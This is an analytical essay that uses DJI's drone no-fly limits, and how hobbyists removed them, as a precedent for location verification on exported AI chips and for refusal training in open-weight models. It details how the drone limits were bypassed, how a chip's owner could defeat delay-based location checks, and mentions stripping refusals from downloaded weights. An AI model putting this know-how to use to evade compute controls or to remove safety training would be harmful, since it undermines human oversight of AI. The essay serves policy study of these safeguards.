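# Consumer drone safeguards as a precedent for safeguards on AI chips and open-weight models

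## The three safeguards being compared

A vendor-controlled limit is a restriction a manufacturer builds into a product to stop the owner from using it in certain ways. Phones that run only approved applications have one, and so do printers that reject other companies' ink. In 2013, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced software that kept its drones out of certain airspace. Some owners removed the limits, and DJI patched its software. It began replacing the blocks with warnings in Europe in January 2024 and in the United States a year later.

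Governments that restrict exports of AI chips want to know where the chips are after sale, and some researchers want the chips to stop working if unauthorized users obtain them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train them to refuse harmful requests. Drones, chips and models are very different products, but the safeguards on all three have to keep working when the product belongs to someone who may want to remove them. The question is how far the lessons from drones apply to chips and models.

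### A drone, a chip and a model

From December 2015, a location-based limit called a geofence prevented the DJI Phantom 3 drone from taking off beside an airport by default. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that the drone used GPS to find its position and compared it with a map of no-fly zones. Pilots had some reason to welcome the limit, because consumer drones had flown close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days in August 2015. An owner with a reason to fly near an airport could unlock the zone through an account verified with a payment card or mobile phone number (DJI, 2015). Owners could not unlock the zones around Washington, D.C. and other sensitive places.

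The chip safeguard is much more recent. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA, the American company that leads AI chip design, announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States would have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. A neocloud is a company that rents out computing capacity on such chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the announcement was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

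Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a chip cryptographically proves its identity and what software it runs. A small program on the customer's server collects measurements from the chip, which signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A remote NVIDIA service compares the signed measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA's technical description calls the program read-only and limits attestation to the two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The description includes no mechanism to stop a chip that fails the test from computing.

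Suppose someone downloads a language model, a file of several gigabytes, onto a laptop, turns off the network connection and asks how to make a nerve agent. The model outputs a short apology and a refusal. That refusal came from a file the user controls, without any company's server being involved.

### Terms

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's hardware. A drone's firmware turns stick movements into motor speeds, and a chip's firmware handles jobs such as start-up and power. Anyone who can rewrite the firmware can often rewrite the limit too, so manufacturers sign the firmware. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic signature over the file, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key before it installs or starts the file. The check fails if even one byte has changed. The device can therefore refuse firmware its maker did not approve,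 as long as the checking code has no flaw and the secret key stays secret.

An AI chip is a processor designed for the vast number of simple multiplications needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first made for video games. They are used in data centres, which are buildings full of networked servers, and a leading developer may train a model on more than 100,000 of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and gives this as a reason why rules aimed at these chips need not affect much else.

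Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them for chips. Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a destination or user that its export terms forbid. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are being diverted to China and elsewhere, though nobody knows how many. This has led to interest in location verification, which means checking remotely roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known locations. It is one example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function on a chip or in its firmware that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's location or use.

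A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests it could otherwise fulfil. The developer typically gives the model many examples of such requests and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse.

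A bypass is any change, by anyone, that stops a limit from working. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to remove a safeguard from a product its owner controls. A limit with little tamper resistance can still be worth having if the people it must stop are not trying very hard to get around it.

### The five parts of a limit

Every vendor-controlled limit contains a rule, which sets out what the owner may not do, and a check, which determines whether the rule currently applies. The lock, if there is one, prevents the forbidden use. These parts fail in different ways, though people often speak of them as one ("the drone knows it is near an airport, so it won't fly"). A drone with a working lock will still fly where it should not if its position reading is wrong. A chip that reports its position accurately but has no lock will keep computing in a country where it is not allowed, so the report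 is useful only if somebody acts on it.

The vendor's hold after sale is the control the vendor keeps over a product it no longer owns. It may consist of updates, user accounts, or a server that the product must contact from time to time. A bypass may last only weeks if the vendor can push a fix to every device, but otherwise a good bypass will work indefinitely.

The last point of comparison is who has the authority to keep or drop the limit. A limit can disappear without any attack if whoever has that authority no longer wants it. DJI (2025) described its geofence as a voluntary feature from a time when drones had few formal rules, and chose to end its American no-fly zones on the ground that regulation had matured. In *No Drone Zones*, Ricci (2022) had already doubted that manufacturers would geofence their own products unless governments forced them to or threatened to.

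| Part | DJI drone, 2015 | Exported AI chip, 2026 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No flight in listed zones or above a set height | No transfer to a destination or user that the export terms forbid | No help with requests the developer classes as harmful |
| Check | GPS position against a map | Attestation, location reports, visits to customer sites | The model's own processing of the request |
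| Lock | Flight software blocks take-off or entry | None in Fleet Intelligence; an operating licence in some proposals | A learned tendency to decline |
| Vendor's hold after sale | App and firmware updates; accounts for unlocking | Firmware updates; attestation servers | None over copies already downloaded |
| Authority | DJI, by its own choice | The US government; NVIDIA for its own tool | The developer until release, then whoever holds the file |

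Drones had a working lock from the start, but for exported AI chips the lock is mostly a proposal, which is why the chip column has an empty place. The best known version is the operating licence, a renewable digital permission without which a chip stops working or slows down. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes it in detail. Current legislation is more modest. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced chips verify that the chips have not been diverted. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reported that the bill was under negotiation in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, maintains that the text forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only provides that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function,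 "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which leaves a manufacturer free to add one.

In the open-weight column, the check and the lock are the same thing, because one set of weights produces both the refusals and the useful answers. No separate component inspects a request and triggers a block. The check also has very little information to use. A drone can measure its location, but a model running on a private laptop has only the text it is given, which may misstate who is asking and why.

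### What makes a precedent informative

Limits on products often fail, so a list of failures proves little about a new case. A precedent is more informative the more closely it matches the new case in who is trying to bypass the safeguard, how the safeguard works, and how hard it is to copy a bypass.

The opponent is anyone who wants to remove the limit. DJI designed its 2015 system mainly for new recreational flyers who might enter an airport's airspace by mistake, and years later it still described the system as a tool for education, not enforcement. The security expert Bruce Schneier judged the idea by a harsher standard. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, Schneier (2015) wrote that no-fly zones in drones were basically digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films and music, and that "it will fail in all the ways that DRM fails". An early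 commenter objected that the purpose was to keep ignorant users from breaking laws they had never heard of, not to stop malicious users. Both can be right, because a limit that any determined person can remove may still prevent most accidents.

A chip smuggler knowingly evades the rules. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and warns that commercial versions of the relevant security features do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. If drone hobbyists defeated a certain kind of lock, a smuggling ring with a laboratory can probably defeat it too, but a lock's success against hobbyists is almost no evidence that it would stop the ring. Even the first inference is uncertain, because DJI may have spent less on its lock than a chip designer would, and because thousands of curious owners can sometimes find a flaw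 that a small professional team would miss.

Drones and AI chips both run firmware that the maker can sign, so a weakness in how one device checks signatures could plausibly recur in the other. An open-weight model has no firmware of its own. Its refusals are encoded in its weights, which the owner can alter with the same training methods that instilled the refusals. Experience with signed firmware therefore does not apply to open-weight models, although experience with owners who want to remove a restriction may.

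A limit's survival also depends on how easily a bypass can be repeated. The first bypass might take an expert several months, but the work needed for each later one matters more. A modification made by hand takes work on every device, while a program that does the same job can spread freely. O'Gara and colleagues base much of their case for governing AI through hardware on the fact that data and algorithms are easy to duplicate and share around the world, while a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. But a bypass for that chip may still be easy to copy. If the flaw is in firmware, one discovery could serve every owner of the same model of chip. Open weights are the extreme case, since one person can remove the refusals and publish the altered file for anyone to download.

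### The precedents that writers already use

The most ambitious comparisons are to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens advanced chips to fissile material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) models its institutions on those of nuclear treaties and compares control of chips by several parties to distributing a veto among them. The nearest nuclear counterpart to a lock inside a chip is the permissive action link, a device that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Its weakness as a precedent is that the state that owns the weapon wants the lock to work, while a chip's owner may not.

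Copy protection is a closer match, because the product's owner is often the person trying to defeat it. CNAS compares an operating licence for chips to the product licences that unlock proprietary software, and points to multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

Opponents of chip safeguards prefer to compare them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device which the US government promoted in the 1990s and which gave the authorities a way into private communications. A researcher at AT&T exposed a major design flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included it, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Advocates of location verification answer that iPhones and other consumer devices already have comparable functions, as AI Frontiers'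 *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports. The iPhone comparison addresses whether the engineering is ordinary, which is a separate question from the ones the Clipper comparison raises about who holds the authority and what else the mechanism lets in.

Drones are missing from this list. No author appears to have compared DJI's geofence, as a lock, with safeguards on AI chips or open-weight models. The closest comparison is in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which observed that DJI held about 70% of the consumer drone market and concluded that drone hardware was easier to govern than AI software. It suggested that regulators might require manufacturers to make drones harder to tamper with, so that attackers would need more skill. The argument depends on market concentration, and by that measure today's AI chips are more like drones than software,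 since a few companies design and manufacture nearly all of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses open-weight models and chip safeguards together, but it borrows from aviation only the principle that safety should rest on several independent layers.

The drone comparison is therefore an inference from separate literatures. They do share a comparison to copy protection, which Schneier applied to drones in 2015. CNAS applied a version of it to chips in 2024.

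## How DJI's flight limits worked and how users removed them

DJI's first no-fly zones, from 2013, were mostly around airports, and pilots could not unlock them. In January 2015, according to sUAS News' *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), DJI prepared firmware for its Phantom 2 drones that added a zone centred on downtown Washington, D.C., to match a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company also planned to cover more than 10,000 airports and to stop its drones from crossing national borders.

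In November 2015, DJI wrote that strict geofencing had proved the wrong approach in most cases, and announced a graded system called Geospatial Environment Online (GEO). The new map included prisons and power plants, and could include temporary zones around wildfires or stadium events. GEO began in North America and Europe, and by July 2016 it covered 17 countries with 860 million people, according to DJI (2016).

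### From position to refusal

A drone running GEO matched its GPS position against the map, and its response depended on the kind of zone. In a warning zone, such as a protected wildlife area, the pilot's phone showed a message and the drone kept flying. In an authorization zone, the usual kind around airports in 2015, the drone would not take off or enter until the pilot unlocked the zone through a verified account. In a restricted zone, it would not take off or enter at all. By 2018 DJI had added the enhanced warning zone, where the pilot had to override a warning in the app before the drone would fly, but did not need a verified account.

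In some airport zones, DJI also set a height limit that rose with distance from the airport. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes these zones from a DJI manual. Drones could not fly inside an inner circle, whose radius depended on the airport's size and shape. The height limit started at 20 metres at the edge of the circle and rose outward at 15 degrees, out to a distance of one mile. A drone half a kilometre beyond the inner circle could therefore climb to 20 + 500 × tan 15°, or roughly 154 metres.

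Separate caps on height and speed applied everywhere, whatever the map showed. The height cap was 500 metres, or 1,640 feet. American rules for small drones generally set the limit at 400 feet above the ground, so an unmodified drone could fly more than 1,200 feet above the legal limit. Some other limits seem to have protected the aircraft more than the public. IBTimes UK lists limits on climb and descent speed, and a block on starting up with a battery colder than −12°C.

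### Where the checks ran

The decisive check on DJI's flight limits ran in the aircraft itself. Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues analyzed several later DJI models in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (NDSS, 2023). They found that the flight controller, the computer that reads the sensors and commands the motors, also approves take-off and consults an onboard database of no-fly zones. DJI signed the firmware and encrypted it to make it hard to read. Some of the encryption keys had leaked by then, which let people study the firmware, but they would still need DJI's secret signing key to make a modified version that passes the signature check.

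DJI's app, which ran on the pilot's phone, displayed warnings, received temporary restrictions and let pilots unlock zones. DJI's servers distributed updates and managed accounts. A payment card or phone number shows who unlocked a zone, but not whether that person had permission to fly there. DJI left getting permission to the pilot, and said its verification partner might give the pilot's details to investigators after an incident.

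An ordinary flight needed no approval from a server. In 2015 DJI was still working out what to offer customers who had no internet connection where they flew. It tightened its control in May 2017 by requiring owners to "activate" each drone through their accounts. Under the terms quoted in *DJI, Hackers, Conspiracy Theories and the Geofencing Controversy* (Murison, 2017), a drone that had not been activated would show no live camera picture after the coming firmware update and would fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. Activation partly resembled the operating licences that some researchers propose for chips, because a drone without it lost most of its use wherever it was.

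### Pilots who had permission

The check measured where a drone was, but whether a flight was lawful often depended on who was flying and what permission they had. In 2015, DJI argued against making geofences a legal requirement, saying it had already met authorized operators at work in virtually every area that might deserve one. The zones also did not follow the law closely. DJI drew a five-mile radius around airports because that figure was widely recommended, without checking whether it matched the rules for any particular pilot.

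Some of the angriest complaints therefore came from people who said they were allowed to fly. Sophos News' *Hacked drones flying up, up and away over geofencing restrictions* quotes a pilot who had a paid job near a stadium, in an area his drone treated as a no-fly zone. It also quotes a self-described police operator who refused to wait five days for an authorization when the rest of his paperwork was in order. Kevin Finisterre, a security consultant and persistent critic of DJI, told Murison that the drone restricted him in his local zone even though he had permission to fly there. Others reported that the request forms failed or that DJI took weeks to reply. Nobody seems to have checked these accounts independently, though they fit DJI's description of the problem.

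Another group objected on principle, arguing that how an owner uses a drone is between the owner and the government, and that the manufacturer should have no say after the sale. Murison, who sided with DJI, replied that the threat of punishment deters a drone pilot less than a speeding driver, because the pilot may be miles from the danger and practically anonymous. He also warned that one serious collision would bring stricter rules for everyone.

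In reply, Brendan Schulman, DJI's head of policy, told Murison that verified users could unlock authorization zones instantly and on the spot. By 2017 some pilots could also get restricted zones opened, and Schulman said DJI processed the online form for these in a few days, or faster if the matter was urgent. He said the company could also unlock a fire department's whole territory in advance. According to Schulman, commercial pilots were rarely grounded in front of clients, and some cases were due to a wrong product number or out-of-date software. The offer to public agencies would have addressed the police operator's complaint, provided his department knew about it and had applied.

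DJI also kept calling its limits "advisory". The word fits the warnings, but it is an odd term for limits that stop a drone from taking off. Murison, though sympathetic, thought the company should admit that the system did more than give information.

### The contest of 2017

By April 2017, according to Sophos News, Finisterre and other security specialists were warning DJI about weaknesses in its software. The public contest over the limits began in June, when Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software to Hack Their Way* reported on CopterSafe, a small online business in Russia that sold modifications for DJI drones. Its spokesperson said the idea came from his experience running an aerial video company, which DJI's geofences had kept from filming in places where local administrations had authorized it to fly. He praised DJI's concern for safety but said the limits should follow local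 law.

According to IBTimes UK, CopterSafe charged $200 to remove a Mavic's height limit and $550 for a circuit board that removed a Phantom's no-fly zones and its height and speed limits. The modifications also let drones fly in zones that DJI's own process would not unlock, such as directly above a runway. Finisterre had bought from CopterSafe and vouched for its products, but he told Vice there were much simpler ways to do the same thing.

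Free versions followed within weeks. On July 9, SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017) reported that hackers had reverse-engineered CopterSafe's software and released it for free, and that DJI had issued an update to stop such modifications. By July 17, DJI had also removed the vulnerable firmware versions from its servers and automatically updated drones running them. Murison noted the same day that Finisterre was selling a modified drone on eBay.

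Finisterre said that the flaws he had disclosed, which were already circulating underground, remained open after the update. On August 1 DJI said in a statement that a recent firmware update for all its drones had fixed the reported issues. It added that it would address further modifications without announcing each fix, and that its warranty would not cover damage caused by such modifications. For *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*, Murison (2017) asked people in the modification scene what had changed. One replied that the update was weeks old and that his group had carried on throughout, switching between firmware versions from day to day.

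DJI then tried to win over some of its opponents. On August 28, DJI (2017) announced a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, with rewards from $100 to $30,000. The company acknowledged that many researchers had gone public with software problems because they had no formal way to report them to DJI. It also introduced a multi-step internal review of new app software before release. According to *Drone maker DJI wants you to find its weak spots*, the programme also sought flaws that affected geofencing and height limits, so DJI was offering money for the kind of discovery that CopterSafe had been selling.

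DJI could counter bypasses by sending new code to its apps, but this ability also raised security concerns. Reuters' *World's Biggest Drone Maker Tries to Fix Security Flaw* (September 6, 2017) reported that the apps had been able to load new code whenever the phone was online, without review by Apple or Google. DJI removed the feature and promised a mode that would let pilots disconnect the phone from the internet in flight, though a phone in that mode could not receive temporary flight restrictions. The dispute resumed in 2020, when the security firm Synacktiv criticized the automatic updater in one of DJI's apps. DJI replied that the updater helped keep its no-fly zones intact.

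### Why the limits fell

Carelessness was one reason users could remove the limits. DJI had reportedly left development code in a program it released to customers. Engineers need to change a drone's limits during testing, so the software must let them do so. If that feature remains in the released product, an owner who finds it can remove the limits just by changing a setting. DJI's new pre-release review was a sensible response to this kind of mistake.

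Old firmware was a harder problem to fix. A valid signature proves only that DJI approved a file at some time, and DJI had approved the flawed versions too, so a drone that checks only the signature will still accept them. Removing the old files from DJI's servers did not help much because other people had kept copies, which Murison found were widely available by August. To block old versions, the device itself has to record the oldest version it may accept, and the owner must be unable to reset that record. DJI was already trying to prevent downgrades in the summer of 2017. Finisterre cited this, along with the forced logins, as the point at which the company had entered an arms race with its customers.

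Both problems arose because the owner held all the equipment the limits depended on. Modifiers didn't need to break into DJI's account servers, because the aircraft could take off without contacting them. They could work on a drone at home for as long as they liked, and ruin a few, without DJI noticing. They could also choose which part of the system to attack. CopterSafe's circuit boards gave the drone a false position, which defeated the check without changing the lock. The software modifications changed what the drone would permit. DJI had to protect the map, the position reading, the settings and the update process, because an owner could get around the limits by defeating any one of them.

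### The 2023 study of later drones

Schiller and colleagues, based mainly at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre in Germany, studied the DJI Mini 2, Mavic Air 2 and Mavic 2, together with their remote controls, and repeated some of the work on the newer Mavic 3. DJI had designed these drones after the events of 2017 or had had years to improve them, so the study tests whether those events were due to a young company's bad habits.

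The researchers considered two kinds of attacker. The first only listens to radio signals. DJI drones broadcast an identification signal, called DroneID, so that the police and airports can locate a drone and its pilot. They built a receiver from ordinary components and found that the signal was unencrypted, contrary to what DJI had told the press, and that an operator could falsify some of the data in it, including the pilot's position.

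The second attacker has physical access to the drone, as an owner does. For this case, the researchers read parts of the firmware and used fuzzing, an automatic method of finding faults by sending a device huge numbers of unusual commands. They tested roughly 7.8 million commands, and a full run on one drone took about nine hours. Because many faults do not cause a crash, their program also monitored DJI's phone app for values that changed when they should not have. Monitoring the app uncovered two of the more serious flaws, one of which let the researchers change a serial number that DJI's security documentation called immutable.

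The researchers found 16 vulnerabilities, ranging from low to critical, in four of the five devices they tested. An attacker who controlled the pilot's phone could trigger 14 of them remotely, and some of those would have crashed a drone in flight. Others gave the researchers deep control over the device's software, which they describe as a precondition for disabling limits such as geofencing. One flaw bypassed the firmware signature check on a component that several models shared. The cryptography was sound, but the device could still alter the code after checking it, so a valid signature did not guarantee that the signed code would run.

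DJI fixed all the reported flaws, and the researchers thanked it for its cooperation and speed. They judged that its protections made analysis harder but not impossible. That is some progress, since by 2023 it took a university team with a purpose-built testing system to find the kind of flaws hobbyists had been sharing in 2017. The comparison is rough, though, because the team was looking for every flaw it could find, while a pilot who wants to fly higher needs only one. The study also doesn't measure how many people were still modifying their drones.

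### How many owners removed the limits

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many users removed the limits. In July 2017 Schulman told Murison that "a very small minority" of customers were trying to get around them, but he gave no number, and DJI had an obvious interest in making the group sound small. CopterSafe mentioned satisfied customers without saying how many, and the free versions left no sales records.

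The study by Wallace and colleagues comes closest to a measurement. For 19 days in February and March 2018, they ran an AeroScope, DJI's device for receiving its drones' identification signals, on a rooftop in Tampa, Florida. After discarding incomplete records, they compared the remaining 258 detections, from 77 drones, with DJI's zone map.

| Zone | What a pilot had to do to fly there | Detections, of 258 |
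|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing; the app showed a message | 227 |
| Enhanced warning | Override the warning in the app | 129 |
| Authorization | Unlock with a verified account | 2 |
| Restricted | Obtain an unlock from DJI | 0 |

(The zones overlap, so some detections count more than once.)

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing deterred pilots only where it restricted the flight in some way. The figures suggest this, but the zones differed in size and in how many people would want to fly in them, and the study has no figures for the same places without a geofence. The sample is also small. Even if one drone in 50 around Tampa had been entering restricted zones, a random sample of 77 would have contained none of them about a fifth of the time. The two flights in authorization zones are not evidence of tampering, because the pilots could have used the ordinary unlock.

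A survey using AeroScope could also miss the owners who had modified their drones most thoroughly, or record the wrong location for them. AeroScope relied on the data each drone transmitted about itself, and Schiller and colleagues later showed that an operator could falsify some of it.

A flight above the usual legal limit of 400 feet is not in itself evidence that the user had modified the drone, because DJI's cap was 1,640 feet. In Tampa, 47 of the 258 detections were above 400 feet, and the highest flight reached 1,606 feet, just under the cap. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a much larger survey sponsored by the FAA, used sensors near airports and other aviation sites in Indiana and Florida. Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, at least 573 peaked between 400 and 500 feet and at least 781 went higher, according to Runway Girl Network, an aviation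 news site. Together these are more than a fifth of the total, though some of the pilots may have had FAA approval.

Flights inside the zones are just as hard to interpret. AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* describes another study, at Daytona Beach International Airport, in which researchers thought DJI's geofence might have stopped two of the drones they detected close to the airport. They could not determine how or why other flights there had been possible. Data from a ground sensor can look the same whether the pilot lawfully unlocked the zone, the map had a gap or the drone had been modified.

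The available records are not enough to estimate how often DJI's geofence succeeded or failed. There is no count of modified drones, so it is unclear whether the 2017 tools reached one owner in a thousand or one in ten, or whether DJI's updates lowered the number. Estimating how many dangerous flights the limits prevented would also require some idea of where the same owners would have flown without them.

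## Checking location: satellite position and signal delay

DJI's geofence used a position that the drone calculated itself. Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their positions, and a receiver in the drone calculates its own position from when the signals arrive. The drone sends nothing back, so nobody outside it measures where it is. The flight software relies on the receiver, and CopterSafe's circuit boards exploited this weakness.

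Most proposals for AI chips do not rely on self-reported positions. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. Researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change, and another team built a proof of concept for about $200. GPS reception is also poor inside data centres.

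IAPS favours delay-based verification. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Although the message travels over the owner's network, the landmark measures how long the exchange took using a clock the inspector controls.

Signal delay is much less precise than GPS. IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at roughly 3 to 100 metres and that of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. A drone maker could not use timing to keep aircraft a mile from a runway, but an export official checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China can tolerate a much larger error.

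### The distance bound

Let *t* be the time between sending the message and receiving the reply, *v* the fastest speed at which the signal could travel, and *d* the straight-line distance from landmark to chip. The message covers at least *d* on the way out and at least *d* on the way back, whatever route it takes. It cannot cover more than *v* × *t* altogether. So 2*d* ≤ *v* × *t*, which gives

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

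Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a signal's round trip to the chip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is about 400 km if the signal went through fibre the whole way.

The signal can take different routes out and back, and only the landmark needs an accurate clock. But the measured round-trip time includes the time the chip takes to sign, and the landmark can subtract only the shortest time that signing could take. If the signal travels at the speed of light, each remaining millisecond adds 150 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. In fibre, it adds 100 km.

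One measurement puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

IAPS works through a case in which a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. From a data centre in Tokyo, the average one-way delay to Osaka is 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is very unlikely to be in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers much of East Asia, including Japan, so nobody can rule out that the chip is in China, but the measurement doesn't show that it is there.

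The Tokyo result depends on the choice of speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal travels about 1,400 km in 4.665 milliseconds, far enough to reach Shanghai, which is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka. A chip that really is in Tokyo would therefore fail a test that used this stricter physical limit. IAPS tried the vacuum speed on real delay data and found that such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

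A closer landmark largely solves this problem. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within about 13 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan, even if its signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A server in Singapore can normally reply much faster.

### What the owner can change

An owner can delay a chip's reply, which enlarges the circle in which the chip could be located but cannot make a distant chip look close. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore calls round-trip time one-sided evidence. A fast reply places the chip near the landmark, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away.

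Delaying a chip's replies helps a smuggler if officials must prove that the chip is in China, because the delay can widen the circle where the chip could be until it covers half the world. It doesn't help if the owner must prove that the chip is in Singapore, since slow replies would keep the owner from proving it. IAPS recommends a fixed time limit, beyond which officials treat a chip's location as unproven. AI Frontiers adds that a suspiciously wide region could itself prompt an investigation.

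Location is harder to check near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a small added delay could make the circle of possible locations cover both. Some systems estimate the chip's most likely position, not just the area it must be in, and adding different delays towards different landmarks can shift that estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

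The claim that an owner cannot remove delay is true only of the minimum set by the speed of light. Ordinary internet traffic is far slower than that minimum because it takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. An owner with a private line can remove much of this excess delay.

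That matters if the landmark converts delay into distance using normal internet speeds. A later design document without named authors, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes calibrating landmarks by having them measure the delays between one another. They would then draw a curve for the greatest likely distance at each delay, with about 95% of the measurements below it. This gives smaller circles than the fibre formula, but the limit is statistical, so a chip on an unusually fast line could lie outside it. The document argues that exploiting this would take significant resources and risk detection through other checks. But IAPS estimates that renting a fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, and thinks that many potential adversaries already have access to such lines.

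A private fibre line doesn't help an owner beat the fibre formula, because the formula already assumes a direct path. Radio and laser links through air or space can be faster than fibre, so only a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is completely firm. A regulator has to choose between a limit that no owner can beat and one that honest owners can easily meet, unless it can afford to put landmarks close enough to the chips to achieve both.

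### Why the secret key matters

Suppose an owner in Shanghai puts an ordinary computer beside the landmark in Singapore to answer the message quickly. The computer cannot produce the chip's signature, so it has to forward the message to the chip in Shanghai and wait for the reply, which adds the delay the owner hoped to hide.

The argument fails if the key leaves the chip. A machine in Singapore could then sign with a copy while the real chip worked in Shanghai, and the landmark would measure the distance to the wrong machine. The server around the chip is another possible weak point. According to the later design document, most AI chips cannot run the exchange by themselves, so the server's main processor has to handle it. That processor must pass on signed messages without being able to copy the key or create signatures itself.

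James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to NVIDIA's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by physical quirks instead, because keys might be extracted. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Alpay and Alpay also reached 100% with a method based on tiny timing differences inside the chip, but they were distinguishing two chips of different models. Distinguishing two chips of the same model is harder, and it matters because a smuggler could obtain another chip of the same model.

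### Published accuracy and cost

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says delay-based verification is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). CSET says about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even at 20 miles, a check could not reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

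These are general estimates, and the research behind such figures mostly concerns ordinary computers. The later design document cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz, which used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe with a median error under 100 km, and a 2024 study, which achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, to time connections to machines with actual AI chips. They rented the GPUs as ordinary customers, without access to NVIDIA's keys. Their first attempt, with 30 landmarks, narrowed the location to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of eleven false locations but could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik.

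The test of a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, reversed the direction and timed the connection from each of 169 devices to the chip's server. One device was discarded because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The nearest of them measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km away by fibre. An older V100 chip, whose nearest reliable device was farther away, was placed within 270 km of its declared site. In both cases the measurements ruled out all eleven false locations.

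| Source | Figure | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | About 80 km | General estimate |
| CSET, relayed by Voltgrid News | About 32 km | Best case |
| Kohls and Diaz | Under 100 km | Median error in Europe, 80 landmarks |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 44 km | Distance from the claimed site, one chip |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 270 km | Distance from the claimed site, one chip |

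The figures measure different things, so the smallest does not necessarily come from the best system. A median error of 100 km means that half the estimates were off by more than that. The hosts in the GPU tests were also not trying to deceive anyone. The faulty device shows that the landmarks' own positions need checking.

For most export questions, though, any of these accuracies would be enough. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, and both are far from mainland China. Even the worst result in the table would distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, provided the owner had to prove the location and the chip's responses were genuine.

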